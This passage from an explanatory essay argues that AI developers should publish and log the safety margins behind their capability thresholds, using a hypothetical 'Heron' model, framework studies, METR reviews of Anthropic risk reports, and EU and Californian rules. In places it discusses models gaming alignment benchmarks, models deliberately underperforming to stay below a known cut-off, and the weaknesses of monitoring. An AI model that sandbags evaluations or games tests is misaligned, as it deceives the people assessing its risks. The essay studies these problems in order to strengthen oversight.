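Now suppose the company halves the margin before it releases Heron 2, which scores 66%. The obvious way is to raise the cut-off to 70%. Anyone who kept the old entry can see the 10-point rise, but they can't tell from the short entry how much caution the company gave up. It could be half or all of it, or none if new research moved the danger point to 90%.

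A reader of the full entry can see that the margin fell from 20 points to 10 and can work out the effect. If the elicitation gap is exactly 15 points and sampling is the only other error, a model exactly at the danger point would score about 65% in the routine test. It would pass about 2% of the time with a cut-off of 60%, and about 98% of the time with a cut-off of 70%. The 10 points that were removed had provided nearly all of the protection, because the remaining 10 are too few to cover the elicitation gap.

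The company could also leave the cut-off at 60% but stop giving the model a search tool, which in this example lowers every score by 10 points. Heron 2 then scores 56% and passes. A model at the danger point would score about 55%, so it would nearly always pass too. The short entry shows the same cut-off as before, so nothing looks wrong. The full entry shows that the test conditions have changed, so a reader knows that the 80% and the 15 points don't apply until the company measures them again.

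The full entry is harder to cheat, but a determined company could still do it. It could announce that its best estimate of the danger point is now 90%, raise the cut-off to 70% and still report a margin of 20 points. If the danger point is really still 80%, the true margin has halved. Readers could see from the log that the estimate rose by 10 points shortly before a model that would have failed under the old cut-off, and could ask for the evidence. It would help if the company also had to publish each new model's result under the previous rule. In this case that would be 66% against a cut-off of 60%, which would show that the new rule had decided the outcome.

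### Changelogs, redlines and system cards

No developer publishes an entry as complete as Heron's, but parts of one are scattered across several kinds of document.

A redline marks every word that differs between two editions of a policy. Anyone with both editions can make one, so it doesn't depend on the company's candour, but it doesn't explain the changes. A changelog gives reasons, but the company chooses which changes to mention. For example, a redline of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would show the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons, which the company did not explain. Changelogs can also include facts that no redline would show, as when Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer.

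Both kinds of record cover only the text of the policy. Since October 2024 that text has not included Anthropic's specific tests, so the later change to the virology cut-off appears only in the system cards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assesses how much twelve companies' frameworks commit them to. The researchers, from SaferAI, adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They scored every company on every criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

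Margins belong mostly to the part of the study on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it turns that into thresholds. The median score there was 17%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. For risk analysis it was 39%, the lowest of the study's four parts, compared with 75% for governance. A company can copy many good governance rules from its rivals, but it will find fewer good examples of how to state a threshold.

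All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues want explicit tolerances partly so that outsiders have a reference point for noticing if a company later weakens them. This is also the main argument for stating a margin.

They found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific over time without a clear justification. They write that without logs that give reasons, outsiders "cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening of commitments".

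The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that the scores show whether companies made written commitments, not how good those commitments are or what the companies did. The study also came before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic's score includes no credit for its risk reports and no penalty for the commitments it dropped.

### Risk reports and their redactions

The series of risk reports that Anthropic began in February 2026 is the nearest thing to a running record. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), has a section on how the policy has changed since the first, including changes to the wording of thresholds and the rules on redaction. Readers can also compare the ratings in the two reports. The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*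 (2026).

Anthropic also retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Outsiders would have had trouble finding this gap, so the disclosure is good evidence that the company uses its reports to correct mistakes. It also shows that a record can be wrong for most of a year even when the company is sincere.

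In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

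If they are right, these models were safe mainly because of a margin in capability, and each stronger model uses up some of it. Readers can't tell from a rating of "low" how much is left. A fuller record would include an estimate of how much more capable a model could become before the argument failed, just as Heron's entry includes the 8 points between its score and the cut-off.

Readers of a redacted report can't assume that the missing passages would leave their conclusions unchanged. The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that the company had withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One case doesn't establish that redactions usually conceal bad news, and a company can have a safety reason to redact, since describing a monitoring system's weaknesses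 could help someone exploit them.

The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it on the report alone. METR had much more access for a second pair of documents, which it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

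These two findings are compatible, because an early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed well before the risk becomes high. The second matters more for tracking margins, though, because a company can use up its whole early-warning margin while its risk rating stays at "low". A series of ratings is therefore a poor substitute for a record of the margin itself.

The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion document, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

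Earlier redactions seem to have mattered less. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it saw five passages that the public did not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing important to METR's conclusions. The later work dealt with how much AI speeds up AI research, which is more commercially sensitive than most topics, so this isn't necessarily a trend. But Anthropic also had the most trouble ruling out its thresholds in that area, and it is where an outside reader would most like to see the margin.

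### What European and Californian law require

The European rules come closest to requiring a record of the margin, although most of that record would go to a regulator. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign the Code to judge each serious risk "incorporating a safety margin", which must "be appropriate for the systemic risk". The measure does not say how large the margin should be.

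Other measures supply several of the missing items:

- Under Measure 7.2, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report before it puts a model on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.
- Under Measure 7.3, the same report must describe how the company ran and scored its tests, and how it elicited the model's abilities.
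- Under Measure 1.3, every update to a framework needs a changelog with a version number, a date, and an account of "how and why" the company made the change. Companies must also assess their framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and list any cases in which they did not follow it.

An official with the successive reports on Heron and Heron 2 could probably catch all three ways of halving the margin, including the missing search tool. But that depends on how companies interpret "details". A company that wrote only that its margin was "appropriate and conservative" would give the AI Office about as much information as the public gets from the short entry.

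California requires less but makes more of it public. SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, doesn't require a safety margin. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, according to the provisions METR quotes in its survey of frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

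The duty to give reasons would have applied to the kind of unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues found. It has a large gap, though, because it covers only changes to the framework. If a company keeps its cut-offs in system cards, it can raise one from 60% to 70% without modifying the framework. Removing the search tool from the test would be even less likely to count as a framework change. Regulators could close the gap by treating any change as material if it would have altered a past model's result, wherever the company had written the rule down.

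Neither system has much of an enforcement record. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not begin enforcing the rules until 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model. In California, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is probably small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

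California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November, but over cybersecurity incidents rather than margins. The suit followed a subpoena he served in late September as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports an accusation of deceptive safety claims.

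The risk of a suit over deceptive claims could give companies a reason to make sure that what they publish about their margins is true. It could also give them a reason to publish less, because a court can test a claim of "20 points, measured on an older model" much more easily than a claim of "conservative" thresholds. Companies would gain less from vagueness if the law required all of them to state the size of the margin.

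### Objections to publishing a margin

#### Developers could train towards the cut-off

Once a company has published a cut-off, it could adjust its models or its training data to score just below it. The risk is greatest when the test is public too. According to METR's survey, the coding company Magic commits to building a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models pass 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. A company in that position could choose to stop just below 50%, though there is no sign that Magic has manipulated its score. The problem extends to alignment tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game the published alignment benchmarks.

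Keeping the cut-off from the public does little to stop a model being trained towards it, because the company's own staff are best placed to do that and already know the cut-off. Keeping the questions secret is more useful. An outside reviewer could write 400 new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores. Scores on two sets of that size should differ by less than about 7 points in 95% of cases. If Heron scored 52% on the company's questions and 65% on the reviewer's, the company's test would be understating what the model can do.

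Models that underperform on purpose are a better reason for secrecy, since a model whose training data included the cut-off could use it to choose a target score. Even then, the company only has to hide the record until the test is over. Before testing begins, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short string of characters calculated from the text. When it publishes the record afterwards, anyone can recalculate the string and confirm that the company didn't change the cut-off after seeing the score. The next generation of models could still learn the old cut-off, so the company would have to change its tests regularly and explain how the new scores relate to the old ones.

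#### Details could help attackers

An attacker learns very little from knowing that Heron's margin is 20 points. He might learn which company's model is closest to being useful to him, but he could find that out by trying the models. He would learn more from the test questions, from transcripts in which the model gave good advice, or from a description of the requests that the safeguards miss.

These details can go to a reviewer while the sizes, units, dates and general reasons stay public. The EU's Code already works partly like this. A company must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but it doesn't have to publish them. This compromise works less well for automated AI research, where evidence about the margin may reveal how a company has sped up its work.

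Reviewers can also find mistakes that the public could not. In its review of Anthropic's first risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and explained the differences between them, which is the sort of dated log a margin record needs.

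The reviewer may not be independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. According to the essay, METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and has social ties to the company that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

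In its published work, METR sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and again in October, but it has agreed every time that the risk was low. That could be because the risk was low or because the reviewers were too friendly, and a reader who can't see the evidence has no good way to tell.

The terms of access matter as much as the reviewer's character. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analyses, but it kept the right to redact non-public information and used that right heavily in November.

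A regulator has powers that METR lacks, but it needs enough people to use them. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces their statement.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outside scientists can judge the reviewers. She accepts that companies will have to redact some of it. For margins, only the best estimate, the cut-off and the log have to be public. A reviewer who is friendly to the company could then still be too generous about the evidence, but couldn't help it halve its margin unnoticed.

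#### A stated margin could be false precision

Of Heron's 20 points, 15 come from a single older model, and the danger point is an expert guess. Because the number looks scientific, readers may trust it too much, and staff may defend it when they should question it. Anthropic's 6x buffer had the same fault, since nobody could convert it into a test score.

One answer is that the company has to put its cut-off somewhere, and a bare 60% is just as precise as a 20-point margin. The 60% rests on the same guesses, but readers can't see them. The reactor rule's 2% shows that a number can be useful even if its origin is uncertain.

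A margin can also be qualitative. Stelling and colleagues object to subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable", but would accept qualitative conditions that someone could check. For example, a company could state that it will apply stronger safeguards once a model can guide novices through any two of the five hardest steps in a procedure, even though it thinks real danger requires all five. Outsiders could then argue about whether a margin of three steps is enough.

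When a company does use numbers, it should publish the range as well as the best estimate, and readers should take the range seriously. Heron's experts put the danger point between 70% and 90%. If it is 70%, a model at that point would score about 55% in the routine test and would usually pass. To cover the whole range, the company would need a cut-off of 50%. Heron scored 52%, so it would have needed stronger safeguards. A critic would need the full entry, not the short one, to make that argument.
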